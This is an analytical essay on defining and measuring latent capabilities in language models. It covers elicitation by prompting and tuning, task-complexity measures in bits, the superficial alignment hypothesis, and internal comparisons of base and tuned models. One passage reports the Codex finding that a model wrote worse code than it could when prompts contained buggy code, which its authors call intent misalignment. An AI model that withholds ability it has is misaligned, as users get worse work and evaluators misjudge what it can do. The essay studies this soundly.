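Since the early twentieth century, some philosophers have given a conditional analysis of human ability, in which saying that a person can do something means that they would do it if they tried. This analysis can also apply to language models. On this account, a model has a capability if there are some conditions, such as a suitable prompt and sampling method, under which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model "tries" when its output is best explained as an attempt at the task, which doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

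This account closely matches the sum over kinds of document. The two invented models that both scored 18 percent there score 90 and 30 percent if we count only the responses that attempt the problem. Worked examples help with the baker problem mainly by making an attempt more likely. Prompting the model to reason step by step mostly makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

A tester can check whether an output was an attempt by changing the question. If the model is working out the number of rolls, changing 24 to 25 should change its answer, while changing "rolls" to "buns" should not. The random-number program fails this test because its answer changes regardless of the question. The test also detects copying. If all three worked examples ended in 27, a model that repeated the last answer would get the baker problem right, but it would still answer 27 when the baker made 25 rolls.

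On this account, a full evaluation uses many questions and several prompts. The tester discards every output that was not an attempt to answer, then checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one prompt. The tester must fix the rule for discarding outputs in advance, and the rule must not depend on whether the answer is correct. Otherwise, a tester could dismiss every wrong answer as not trying and conclude that the model can do any task.

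Even with a fixed rule, some outputs are hard to classify. GPT-3's claim that a pumpkin is a strong magnet may have been a failed attempt at physics or a successful joke. Further questions about cannonballs might make one explanation more likely, but behavior alone may never settle the question, and researchers might have to examine the network's internal computations. The number of attempts matters too. If a model attempts only the 20 easiest of 100 problems and gets 18 right, that is little evidence about the other 80.

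The account also faces an old objection. If a model were trained so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt some task, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would seem odd to say that it can do the task. Philosophers have made the same point about people who would succeed at something but cannot bring themselves to try. One fix is to require that some action that would lead to success be practically available. For a language model, availability could mean the probability that it produces text that counts as that action. This answers the objection, but we again have to decide how small a probability is too small.

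The objection doesn't apply to the baker case, because three examples are enough to make the model attempt the problem. On the conditional account, the model was able to solve the problem before anyone added the examples, provided that it also solves similar problems.

### Unable, or not doing what the user wants

In 2021, OpenAI's researchers needed to define what it means for a model to have a capability. Codex, their model for writing code, wrote worse code when the prompt contained code with subtle bugs than when it contained good code, and they wanted to know whether Codex lacked the ability to do better.

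The appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) defines a model as capable of a task if someone can get it to perform the task through better prompts, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, direct changes to the network, or any other technique that draws on latent abilities instead of adding new ones. A model also counts as capable of a task if it can do something else that requires that task as a step.

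The appendix then distinguishes inability from intent misalignment. It calls a model intent misaligned if the model gives one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can tell when the user wants one rather than the other.

Codex met the first condition, because it wrote better code after good code. The evidence for the second was thinner. Telling Codex to write correct code helped only a little, and the researchers assumed, without testing it, that they could easily fine-tune the model to detect such an instruction. They also considered whether buggy prompts were so unusual that they left the model unable to write good code, but thought this unlikely because the training data from GitHub contained plenty of bad code. The gap between the code Codex wrote and the code it could write grew with model size, so making models more capable would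 not remove it.

By this definition, the base model is capable of solving the baker problem, because adding three examples is a form of better prompting. It is less clear whether the model also counts as misaligned. That depends on whether it can tell if a prompt comes from a user who wants an answer or from a page of exercises. The examples do not test this, because they replace the ambiguous prompt with a clear one.

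The researchers admit in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties". One problem is that it is partly circular, because it counts only techniques that draw on latent abilities, and the difference between latent and new abilities is what we wanted to define.

The limit on fine-tuning data is very loose, though it isn't circular. Post-training of the Olmo 3 models, meaning everything after pretraining and mid-training, used about 45 billion tokens. That is less than 1 percent of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the first stage of pretraining for the 7-billion-weight model. If that counts as "much smaller", then the base model would count as already capable of everything the finished assistant can do.

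If a capability is anything a model could be made to do, the definition covers almost everything unless it limits how much someone can add. A network with random weights can learn to solve mathematics problems if someone trains it for long enough, since every base model started that way. The random network would therefore meet the definition along with a base model that needs only three examples, even though someone has to add far more to the random network.

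### Measuring what has to be added

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure that amount in bits. They define a task $T$ as a distribution of questions together with a rule for scoring answers. A program $P$ takes a question and returns an answer, and its score is its average over the questions. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$, given a model's weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with access to the model:

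$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the program $P$ with access to the model's weights. Without access to any model, the complexity is $C(T_\delta)$. The difference between the complexities with and without the model is the information the model contains about the task at that score.

The program does not have to use the model it is given. A long enough program could contain the complete weights of a better model and use those instead, so any achievable score can be reached with any model, even a random one. Reaching a score therefore shows something about the model only when the length of the program is taken into account.

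In the baker case, the program consists of the three worked examples and a few lines of code that put them before each question and run the model. If this raises the model's score on such problems from 18 to 85 percent, then the shortest program that reaches 85 percent is no longer than this one. We can then ask how long a program the model needs to reach a given score, instead of whether it "has" the capability.

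No algorithm can calculate the shortest length in general. But any program that reaches the target shows that the shortest one is no longer than that, so researchers can estimate the complexity from above by searching for short programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds:

- Prompting programs contain compressed instructions or examples and put them before each question.
- Data programs contain compressed training examples, fine-tune the model on them, and then answer the questions.
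- Adapter programs contain a set of extra weights, trained in advance, that modify the model.

The text was compressed using the model itself. A token to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is its training loss measured in bits. Text to which the model already assigns high probability therefore adds almost nothing to the program's length.

For each model and task, the researchers kept the programs for which no other program was both shorter and higher-scoring. For Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, the shortest of these programs used prompts, those of medium length used training data, and the longest used adapters.

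Without adaptation, three pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two Olmo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2 percent.

The adaptation itself is even smaller. The script that runs an unadapted model already takes 2,952 bits, so the adaptation adds only about 1,400 bits, or 176 bytes, roughly two lines of plain text. That is too little to hold a list of answers to more than a thousand test problems. Nearly everything the model used to solve them must have been in its weights already, whether as skill or as memorized problems.

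A program of 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as long, raised the score only to 78.4 percent, and the longest programs did not improve on that substantially. This is why the definition includes a target score. Olmo3-32B is very close to solving 72 percent of these problems but may be very far from solving 95 percent.

The pattern was similar in translation. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

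### The same model at three stages of training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B with random weights, after pretraining, and after post-training. No program they tried got Olmo3-7B above 1.1 percent on GSM8K with random weights, while the best program got the pretrained model to 67.6 percent. A program that contained the pretrained weights could bring the random network to the same score, but at 16 bits per weight it would be about 110 billion bits long.

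On IFEval, the best score rose from 26.6 to 68.5 percent. The random model's score looks high because IFEval checks rules such as "do not use commas", which even nonsense text can satisfy.

The pretrained models needed long programs to reach their best scores. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits (roughly 600 kilobytes) on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent on IFEval.

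Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach them, which bears on the debate over the superficial alignment hypothesis. The claim about post-training needs some care because both models' post-training data included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. The program gets shorter whether post-training makes existing knowledge easier to use or adds new knowledge about the task to the weights, and the measure cannot distinguish the two. The researchers acknowledge that the overlap could explain part of the result, so they also ran the comparison on translation and an entailment task.

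Mid-training may also have contributed. In most of their experiments, the pretrained model comes from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before mid-training. If they used the same version here, some of the drop in length may have happened during mid-training, which for Olmo 3 included several billion tokens of instruction data.

### What the lengths leave out

All these lengths are upper bounds, and some are probably far too high. SmolLM3's score on GSM8K stopped rising only when the program reached about 50 billion bits, enough to contain a complete new copy of the model's weights at 16 bits each. But the researchers had produced those weights by fine-tuning on a dataset that compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that stored the dataset and repeated the fine-tuning should in principle reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. A short program may therefore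 exist even when researchers have found only long ones.

The lengths also exclude the code of software libraries, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat as part of the machine that runs the program. Including it would add far more than 545 bytes. In theory, switching to a different machine changes the length for any task by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could be much larger than the lengths themselves. The figure of 4,358 bits is therefore useful mainly for comparison with other lengths measured in the same way, such as the 2,952 bits for the unadapted model.

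There is no principled cutoff at which a program becomes too long, or a score too low, for the model to count as having the capability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole trade-off between length and score rather than choose a cutoff. They also cannot measure how much information a model contains about a task, because that would require finding the shortest program that works without any model.

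A short program can still be hard to find. The measure counts the bits in the finished program, not the work of searching for it. For example, some of the adapters were produced using the full GSM8K training data, but only the adapters were counted. A 60-bit password is short, but someone guessing at random would have about $10^{18}$ possibilities to try. Similarly, a capability can take few bits to specify and still stay hidden from a tester who doesn't know what to type.

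### Counting what the model learns

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that researchers can calculate directly. They start from the observation that a latent capability and an absent one can produce the same score when a model has no examples, and they look at how quickly the model improves during fine-tuning. For each training example, they take the model's loss before it has trained on that example and subtract the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum is the excess description length:

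$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights just before training on example $i$, and $\theta^*$ for the final weights. As an invented example, suppose two models start with a loss of 3 and end with a loss of 0.5 after 100 examples. One has a loss of 3 on the first two examples and 0.5 on all the others, so its total excess is 5, or about 7 bits. The other improves steadily over all 100 examples, so its total is 125, or about 180 bits. Both models have the same loss before and after training, but the second had to learn much more.

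The calculation needs only the training record and a test set, but the result depends on the training method. If the learning rate is too low, a model that already has the ability will improve slowly and appear to be learning it from scratch. Donoway and colleagues also show that learning the format of the answers causes a rapid early change in the loss, separate from gaining the capability itself.

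*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and reports that when training brings out a capability the model already has, a few bits from a single example can produce a large share of the model's best performance. Changing very few weights can have a similar effect. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters of a pretrained model closed up to half of the gap in its performance.

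## Does instruction tuning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

A language model can improve greatly when training changes only a few of its weights, which suggests that some training brings out abilities the model already had. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues claimed that instruction tuning generally works this way. According to their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" during pretraining, and later tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that if tuning is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough, and they tested this with LIMA.

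Researchers have since argued about two claims under this name. The strong form of the hypothesis is that tuning adds only style, and the weak form is that it adds little information. Suppose a developer tunes a base model on one sentence that contains a new ten-digit phone number. The model has now learned something it did not learn in pretraining, so the strong form is false for this model. But ten random digits contain only about 33 bits of information, so the weak form still holds.

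LIMA's success is consistent with both forms of the hypothesis, since a thousand examples could teach a little more than style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* argues against something close to the strong form. It takes the hypothesis to mean that models learn their knowledge "entirely" during pretraining, and that a few examples should bring a model's score on a task to its maximum.

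### Tuned models against base models with examples

If tuning only brings out abilities, a base model should do about as well as a tuned one once worked examples make the task clear. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tested this in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, using Llama-2 and Mistral models of 7 and 13 billion weights. They tuned 90 models, with a standard recipe of 20,000 examples from 37 of the FLAN datasets. The table shows average scores for Llama-2-13B, in percent. The first six tests are of task types that do not appear in the tuning data.

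| Test | Chance | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Strange stories | 50 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| GSM8K | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Causal judgment | 50 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
| SNLI (entailment, in the tuning data) | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
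| QNLI (related to entailment, not in the tuning data) | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |

On all six unrelated tests, the base model with examples scored higher than the tuned model. On three of them, neither got clearly above chance. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuning gives a model no fundamentally new capabilities, though it extends what the model can do on tasks like those in the tuning data. (The chance level of 25 percent suggests a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, so these scores are not comparable with ordinary GSM8K scores.)

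The last two rows fit this conclusion less well. Tuning more than doubled the score on SNLI, which the model had trained on. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the base model scored at chance even with examples in the prompt. The tuned model scored about ten points higher without having trained on QNLI. Training on related tasks either taught the model something or brought out an ability that the examples did not.

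A further experiment supports the idea that tuning mainly helps a model identify the task an instruction describes. The researchers tuned some models to write two examples of a task before answering, then gave those examples to the untuned base model. Its score on questions about social situations rose from 36.9 to 54.1 percent, and its score on GSM8K rose from 0.7 to 52.0 percent, slightly above the tuned model's. The tuned model could evidently infer the task from the instruction, and the base model could do much of the remaining work once it had the examples.

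The study's main result, a significant rank correlation between the scores of tuned models and those of base models given examples, is weaker evidence. The tests had different chance levels, and some used scales such as BLEU, on which even good translations get low scores. Ordering the tests by score would therefore give similar rankings for almost any two competent models.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also argue that their findings contradict claims that language models pose an existential threat, because the models can only extend patterns from pretraining. Their experiments cannot support such a broad conclusion. The researchers tested models with at most 13 billion weights after one pass over 20,000 examples, which is weak evidence about much larger models after long training.

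### Twenty attempts at each problem

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* compared eight pairs of base and tuned models, with between 0.6 billion and a trillion weights. Each model had 20 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. On GSM8K with eight worked examples, the largest base models did slightly better than their tuned versions. Llama-3-70B solved 95.4 percent of the problems as a base model and 91.5 percent after tuning. The figures were 97.1 and 95.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 97.9 and 95.8 percent for Kimi-K2.

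Because this scoring measures whether a model can ever succeed and not how reliably it does, a much less reliable model can come out ahead. Suppose one model has a 15 percent chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Another always solves 92 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. With 20 attempts, the first model scores

$$1 - 0.85^{20} \approx 96\%$$

and the second scores 92 percent. The first model wins the comparison, although a user who asks once would get a right answer six times as often from the second.

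The researchers also sampled answers from the base and tuned models differently. For a base model, they began each attempt with a different one of the model's 20 most probable first tokens, then took the most probable token at every later step. For a tuned model, they drew tokens at random at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how varied the draws are. At temperature $T$, software raises each probability to the power $1/T$, here 20, and rescales the results. A token half as likely as the most probable one becomes about one-millionth as likely. The tuned models must therefore have repeated nearly the same answer 20 times on many problems.

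In effect, the base models had 20 attempts and the tuned models often had little more than one, so a difference of one to four points does not show that the base models were better. The results show that large base models can reach a correct answer to nearly every GSM8K problem, so tuning can add little on this test except reliability.

The output format may also have affected the results. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, while a small language model extracted the base models' answers from ordinary text. Four tuned models with between 8 billion and a trillion weights all scored between 67 and 70 percent on GSM8K without worked examples, and above 95 percent with them. A lack of ability is unlikely to have held models of such different sizes to nearly the same score, so a shared obstacle such as the output format is a better explanation.

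The small models give the best evidence in this study that tuning adds abilities. On MATH-500, Llama-3-3B improved from 29.0 percent as a base model to 67.2 percent after tuning, and SmolLM-3B improved from 72.0 to 86.2 percent. Kimi-K2 barely changed, from 93.8 to 94.2 percent. Greater reliability alone is unlikely to explain Llama-3-3B's gain, because the base model solved less than half as many problems even with the advantage of more varied attempts.

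Some of that gain may come from clearer answers. The same base model improved by 17 points on GSM8K when it had worked examples, so its score without them may understate its mathematical ability. Using a second grading program also reduces Llama-3-3B's gain on MATH-500 from 38.2 points to 30.6, and nearly eliminates the 10.8-point lead of Qwen3-14B's base version over its tuned version. Any remaining gain for Llama comes from Meta's whole post-training process, which includes much more than a short round of SFT.

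The study also reports that, on a test of medical calculations called MedCalc, base models did better than their instruction-tuned versions in six of the eight pairs when the prompt contained no examples. This result deserves little weight. The base Qwen3-0.6B solved 93 percent of the diagnosis problems but only 5 percent of those about dates. Diagnosis answers are usually whole numbers on a short scale, so 20 varied attempts will often include the right one by luck. Two of the base models also have identical printed scores in six of the seven categories, which suggests an error.

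### Do scores level off?

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* tests the corollary that a few examples should be enough. Its researchers tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples, from 100 to as many as 10,000. They covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Scores kept rising, roughly according to a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

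Here $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples, and $b$ is a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. The law must eventually fail, because no score can exceed 100 percent, but the scores did not level off early, although the corollary suggests they would. Better base models also stayed ahead throughout, so pretraining still limited what each amount of tuning could achieve.

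The researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error to separate style from reasoning. Format errors fell quickly and leveled off after about 100 examples. Errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500 math problems. Scores followed the same trend on GSM1k, a separate set of similar problems, so memorized test answers are unlikely to explain the improvement.

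The content of the examples mattered as well as their number. Llama-3-8B solved 46.5 percent of GSM8K's test problems after tuning on 1,000 GSM8K examples, but only 14.7 percent after tuning on LIMA's examples.

These results count against the strong form, because the model kept improving after its style had settled. They don't show whether tuning taught the model to reason or made it use existing skills more reliably, and the study itself allows for both.

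The researchers then tested whether tuning can add facts. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's data cutoff in March 2023. For each event, they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version tuned on older multi-step questions, which contained none of the new events. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

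| Condition | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Tuned, direct | Tuned, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| After training on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Training on the events added knowledge. The gain on the direct questions is exaggerated because the training data contained those same questions, but the base model's score on the two-step questions also tripled. This shows that models can learn facts after pretraining when a developer deliberately uses tuning to teach them, but it doesn't show what ordinary instruction tuning does. According to *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), experiments by Ren and colleagues in 2024 suggest that ordinary tuning mainly connects instructions to knowledge a model already has.

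The first row of the table supports that view. Tuning on older questions raised the score on direct questions from 8 to 32 percent without providing any of the answers. The base model must therefore have known, or been able to guess, more of the answers than it gave. In the last row, the prompt supplied the event, and the tuned version still did twice as well on two-step questions. It may have learned how to combine two facts, or it may already have been able to and learned only to do so when a question called for it.

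Vergara-Browne and colleagues have a good answer to the argument from rising scores. In their version of the hypothesis, a short program is enough to bring a pretrained model to a relatively high score on many complex tasks, but a still higher score may require a much longer program. They say the hypothesis should never have implied that a few examples take a model to its best possible score.

But the reply works only for the weak form of the hypothesis. If gaining the last few points of the score requires a lot of information about the task, then tuning adds something at that stage, as the critics said. The reply also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it doesn't specify how short the program or how high the score has to be.

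Their own measurements are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim, that post-training teaches only style. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K by about 24 points. Much of this gain may come from overlap between the post-training data and GSM8K's training problems, but practice on similar problems teaches more than style.

For short tuning, the weak form is close to guaranteed. Given a fixed training procedure, the tuned model cannot contain more new information than the training data. LIMA's 750,000 tokens, at roughly two bits each, contain about 1.5 million bits, or less than 200 kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a related point about attempts to compress the difference between a base model's weights and a tuned model's to one bit per weight. For a model with 3 billion weights, the compressed difference takes up 3 billion bits, while their largest tuning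 dataset compresses to about 30 million bits, which sets a limit a hundred times lower. The limit becomes less useful as datasets grow to millions of examples.

### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from ability inside the network. The last layer of a language model takes $h$, the numbers that represent the text so far, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to give every token a score. Chen and colleagues added an adjustable matrix to it:

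$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

They kept everything that produces $h$ fixed and trained only $\Delta W$ to bring the base model's predictions as close as possible to the chat version's. They call whatever this captures "superficial" because it changes which tokens the model picks but not how it processes the text. The table shows Llama-2-7B's scores in percent. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

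| Version | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 34 |
| Base model with URIAL's prompt | 4.9 | 41 |
| Base model tuned on LIMA | 5.8 | 42 |
| Base model with adjusted last layer | 14.0 | 66 |
| Chat model | 23.0 | 68 |

The adjusted last layer produced nearly all of the chat model's gain on TruthfulQA but only about half of its gain on GSM8K. It fully matched the chat model on tests of toxic and harmful responses. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of what tuning changes is style, but that reasoning also requires deeper changes.

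One example is a problem about the cost of several dozen pastries. The base model added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the adjusted last layer, it multiplied each price by the right quantity, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The chat model got the sum right. Adjusting the last layer could not affect how the model processed the text, but it was enough to make the model set the problem up correctly. This suggests that much of the required reasoning was already available.

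The last layer is an arbitrary boundary between style and ability. In Llama-2-7B, $W$ has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so $\Delta W$ contains about 131 million numbers, which could encode much more than style. Conversely, a model may already have an ability that no change to the last layer can bring out.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the second objection. They see no reason to count knowledge as already present only if a linear layer can reach it. When they applied the method to Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, it gave neither short programs nor high scores compared with other ways of adapting the model. They are right that the base model could have had an ability even if the last layer is not enough to bring it out. But this does not show that the base Llama-2 already had the abilities behind the remaining nine points.

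The table also shows that relying on a single method can be misleading. URIAL raised the GSM8K score by 1.2 points, so a researcher who had tried only that method might have concluded that almost all of the chat model's mathematical ability was new. Adjusting the last layer of the same base model raised the score by more than eight times as much.

### Important changes that add nothing new

Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong but agrees that tuning mostly brings out what is already there. In his newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, 2025), he objects mainly to the word "superficial". Training can get a base model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and its scores on hard tests then rise. The model may have learned the parts of that behavior in pretraining, but the change is much more than cosmetic.

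He compares post-training to a Formula 1 season. A team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, then makes the car much faster through aerodynamics and other adjustments. His example is OLMoE, an open model he worked on. A second version of its post-training raised its average score from 35 to 48, with most of the pretraining unchanged.

A gain like this shows that post-training matters, but not where the abilities came from. Teaching a model entirely new skills could produce the same gain. Lambert acknowledges that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and considers it safer to assume that the model was exposed to it during pretraining. That may be a sensible working assumption, but it is not evidence of where the skill came from.

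He also discusses OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics dataset. Scores kept improving as the number of training examples grew to 14.3 million, but he puts more weight on how early most of the gain came. He counts mid-training, which can involve billions of tokens, as part of post-training, so his view covers far more training than Zhou and colleagues had in mind with LIMA.

### Evidence from inside the network

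A better test score after tuning could mean that the model learned something new or that it shows more of what it already knew. Several groups have therefore compared the internal workings of base and tuned models.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied facts, truthfulness and refusal, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To locate facts, they had the model label paired statements true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They then ran the model on the false statement again, but replaced its internal state at one layer and one token with the state from the true statement. If this pushed the answer toward "true", that position carried information about the fact. They repeated the test at every layer and token to map where the model carried this information.

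For Llama, the maps of the base and instruction-tuned models had correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements, including one from the data used to tune another version of the model. These correlations probably overstate the similarity. The researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so the maps agree automatically wherever both show little effect. At some positions, the maps differed by up to half the full scale.

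The method can show where a network uses information about a fact when it answers, but it does not directly show where the weights store that fact, because the researchers changed the network's internal states and not its weights. It also cannot detect a fact that neither model uses on the test.

Du and colleagues next copied internal states between the base model and the tuned model. Copying from base to tuned almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Tuning had therefore kept the old ways of representing facts and developed new ones, which gives some support to each side.

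The truthfulness direction in a model's space of internal states is the average state for true statements minus the average for false ones. This direction was very similar in base and tuned models. On the tuned model, a classifier built from the base model's direction worked almost as well as one built from the tuned model's own, and sometimes better. On statements about cities, the first was right 95.9 percent of the time and the second 94.7 percent. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model's internal states also changed its true-or-false answers about as effectively as adding its own.

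The result for refusal was different. Du and colleagues defined the refusal direction as the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests. The tuned Llama model refused 98 percent of harmful requests. It refused 1 percent after they removed its own refusal direction, but still refused 95 percent when they removed the base model's direction instead. They conclude that tuning changes how the model represents refusal.

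This is good evidence of a change but weaker evidence that refusal was new, because the base model already refused 21 percent of the harmful requests. It refused so seldom that its refusal direction may have been hard to identify, which would explain why removing that direction from the base model only lowered refusals to 17 percent. Adding the base model's direction to a version of Llama tuned with SFT alone made it refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, so the old direction still had some effect.

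Chen and colleagues found that adjusting the last layer was enough to remove harmful responses, whereas Du and colleagues found that refusal was the behavior whose internal representation changed most. Both can be true because a network can produce the same refusals in different ways. Together, the findings show that a behavior's internal representation can change a lot even when a smaller change would have been enough.

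Du and colleagues did not study instruction following itself, because they found it hard to define and to test in a base model. Wu and colleagues came closer to studying it in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (2023), which examined attention. According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), they found that tuning sharpens a model's attention to the words of the instruction. Measurements of attention can show that a tuned model draws more on those words. To show that this makes the model follow instructions, researchers would also have to alter the attention and see whether the behavior changes. Even if it did, tuning might have strengthened a connection that the base model already had.

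The 2026 layer study compared base models of 1 to 32 billion weights with their SFT versions. Its similarity measure equals 1 when two networks treat the same inputs as alike. In OLMo2-32B, similarity stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The weights also changed most near the end of the network.

When the researchers tuned different parts of the network separately, the middle layers gave the best results, although the final layers might seem the most important to change. Tuning only the middle layers reached 37.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 28 percent for tuning all layers in the same way. Tuning only the first or last fifth of the layers made results worse. Finding out which changes help requires an experiment like this one, because comparing finished models can only show where they differ.

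He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, analyzed the weights directly. Any weight matrix can be written as

$$W = U\,\Sigma\,V^{T}$$

where $U$ and $V$ describe directions in the output and input, and the numbers in $\Sigma$ describe how strongly the matrix stretches each direction. In models based on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, tuning multiplied nearly all of the stretching factors by about the same number, and rotated $U$ and $V$ in nearly the same way. A separately pretrained model of the same design showed no such uniform scaling. He and Cao take this as an explanation of why tuning depends on abilities from pretraining.

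The finding shows that tuning changes weights in a regular way, but not that the tuned network has only the base model's abilities, because a rotation can change what a matrix does to every input even if all the stretching factors stay the same. He and Cao also found the pattern both in an ordinary instruction-tuned model and in one trained to imitate long chains of reasoning, so the pattern alone isn't enough to determine whether a model has gained a new skill or only a new style.

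### Reinforcement learning

Most of these findings concern supervised tuning, often on a few thousand examples, and long reinforcement learning may work differently. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that trained models beat their base models when given few attempts per problem, but that the base models overtook them when given many. They concluded that training made correct answers more likely without extending the range of problems the model could solve. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that base models often reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, and that the trained models stay ahead if only sound reasoning counts. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that much longer training on more varied tasks produced models that could solve problems their base model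 failed in every attempt. Lambert notes that a few thousand prompts of reinforcement learning can improve mathematics more than millions of supervised examples, and takes this as evidence that training brings out existing abilities. But a small number of prompts does not rule out new abilities, because the model produces its own practice material. DeepMind's AlphaZero received only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human by playing against itself.

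## Can instruction tuning hide an ability the base model had?

Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at a task than its base model was. A lower score does not show that the ability is gone, just as a base model's failure to answer a question does not show that it lacks the answer. Tuning may have changed the model's default behavior, in which case a clear instruction should bring the old behavior back. It may have made the ability harder to reach, so that the model needs worked examples, other sampling settings or a little training to show it. Or it may have erased the ability, in which case teaching it again should take about as much data as teaching it to a similar model that never had it.

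### Choosing at random

Tuned models are bad at random choice. Jang, Kim and Lee studied this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, mainly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls, so that it never saw its earlier answers. It answered 42 in 78 percent of the calls. When the range was 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97 percent of the calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 about half the time.

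Next, the researchers told GPT-4o to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it chose B every time. The instruction clearly affected the output, but GPT-4o chose the more likely option each time instead of choosing randomly with the stated probabilities.

They measured the error as the total variation distance between the shares the prompt asked for and the shares the model produced:

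$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of calls in which the model gave answer $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the target share. A perfect match scores 0. If A should come up 70 percent of the time but comes up every time, both options are off by 0.3, so the score is half the sum of these differences, or 0.3. This is also the share of answers that would have to change to match the target.

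Across five tasks of this kind, GPT-4o's average error was 0.52, little better than the 0.54 that a program with no randomness would score by always giving one of the most likely options. Seven other ways of prompting for a single draw, including 20 worked examples and a step-by-step sampling method, left the error at 0.43 or higher. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o to state the probabilities, or to write out 20 draws in a single call, the error fell to 0.03.

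The low figure is less impressive than it looks, because the prompts for these tasks already contained the probabilities, and stating them takes little more than copying. The lists were not random either, since they came out in nearly the same order every time. This suggests that GPT-4o built each list to have the right proportions. When the researchers asked for a list of only one item, the error returned.

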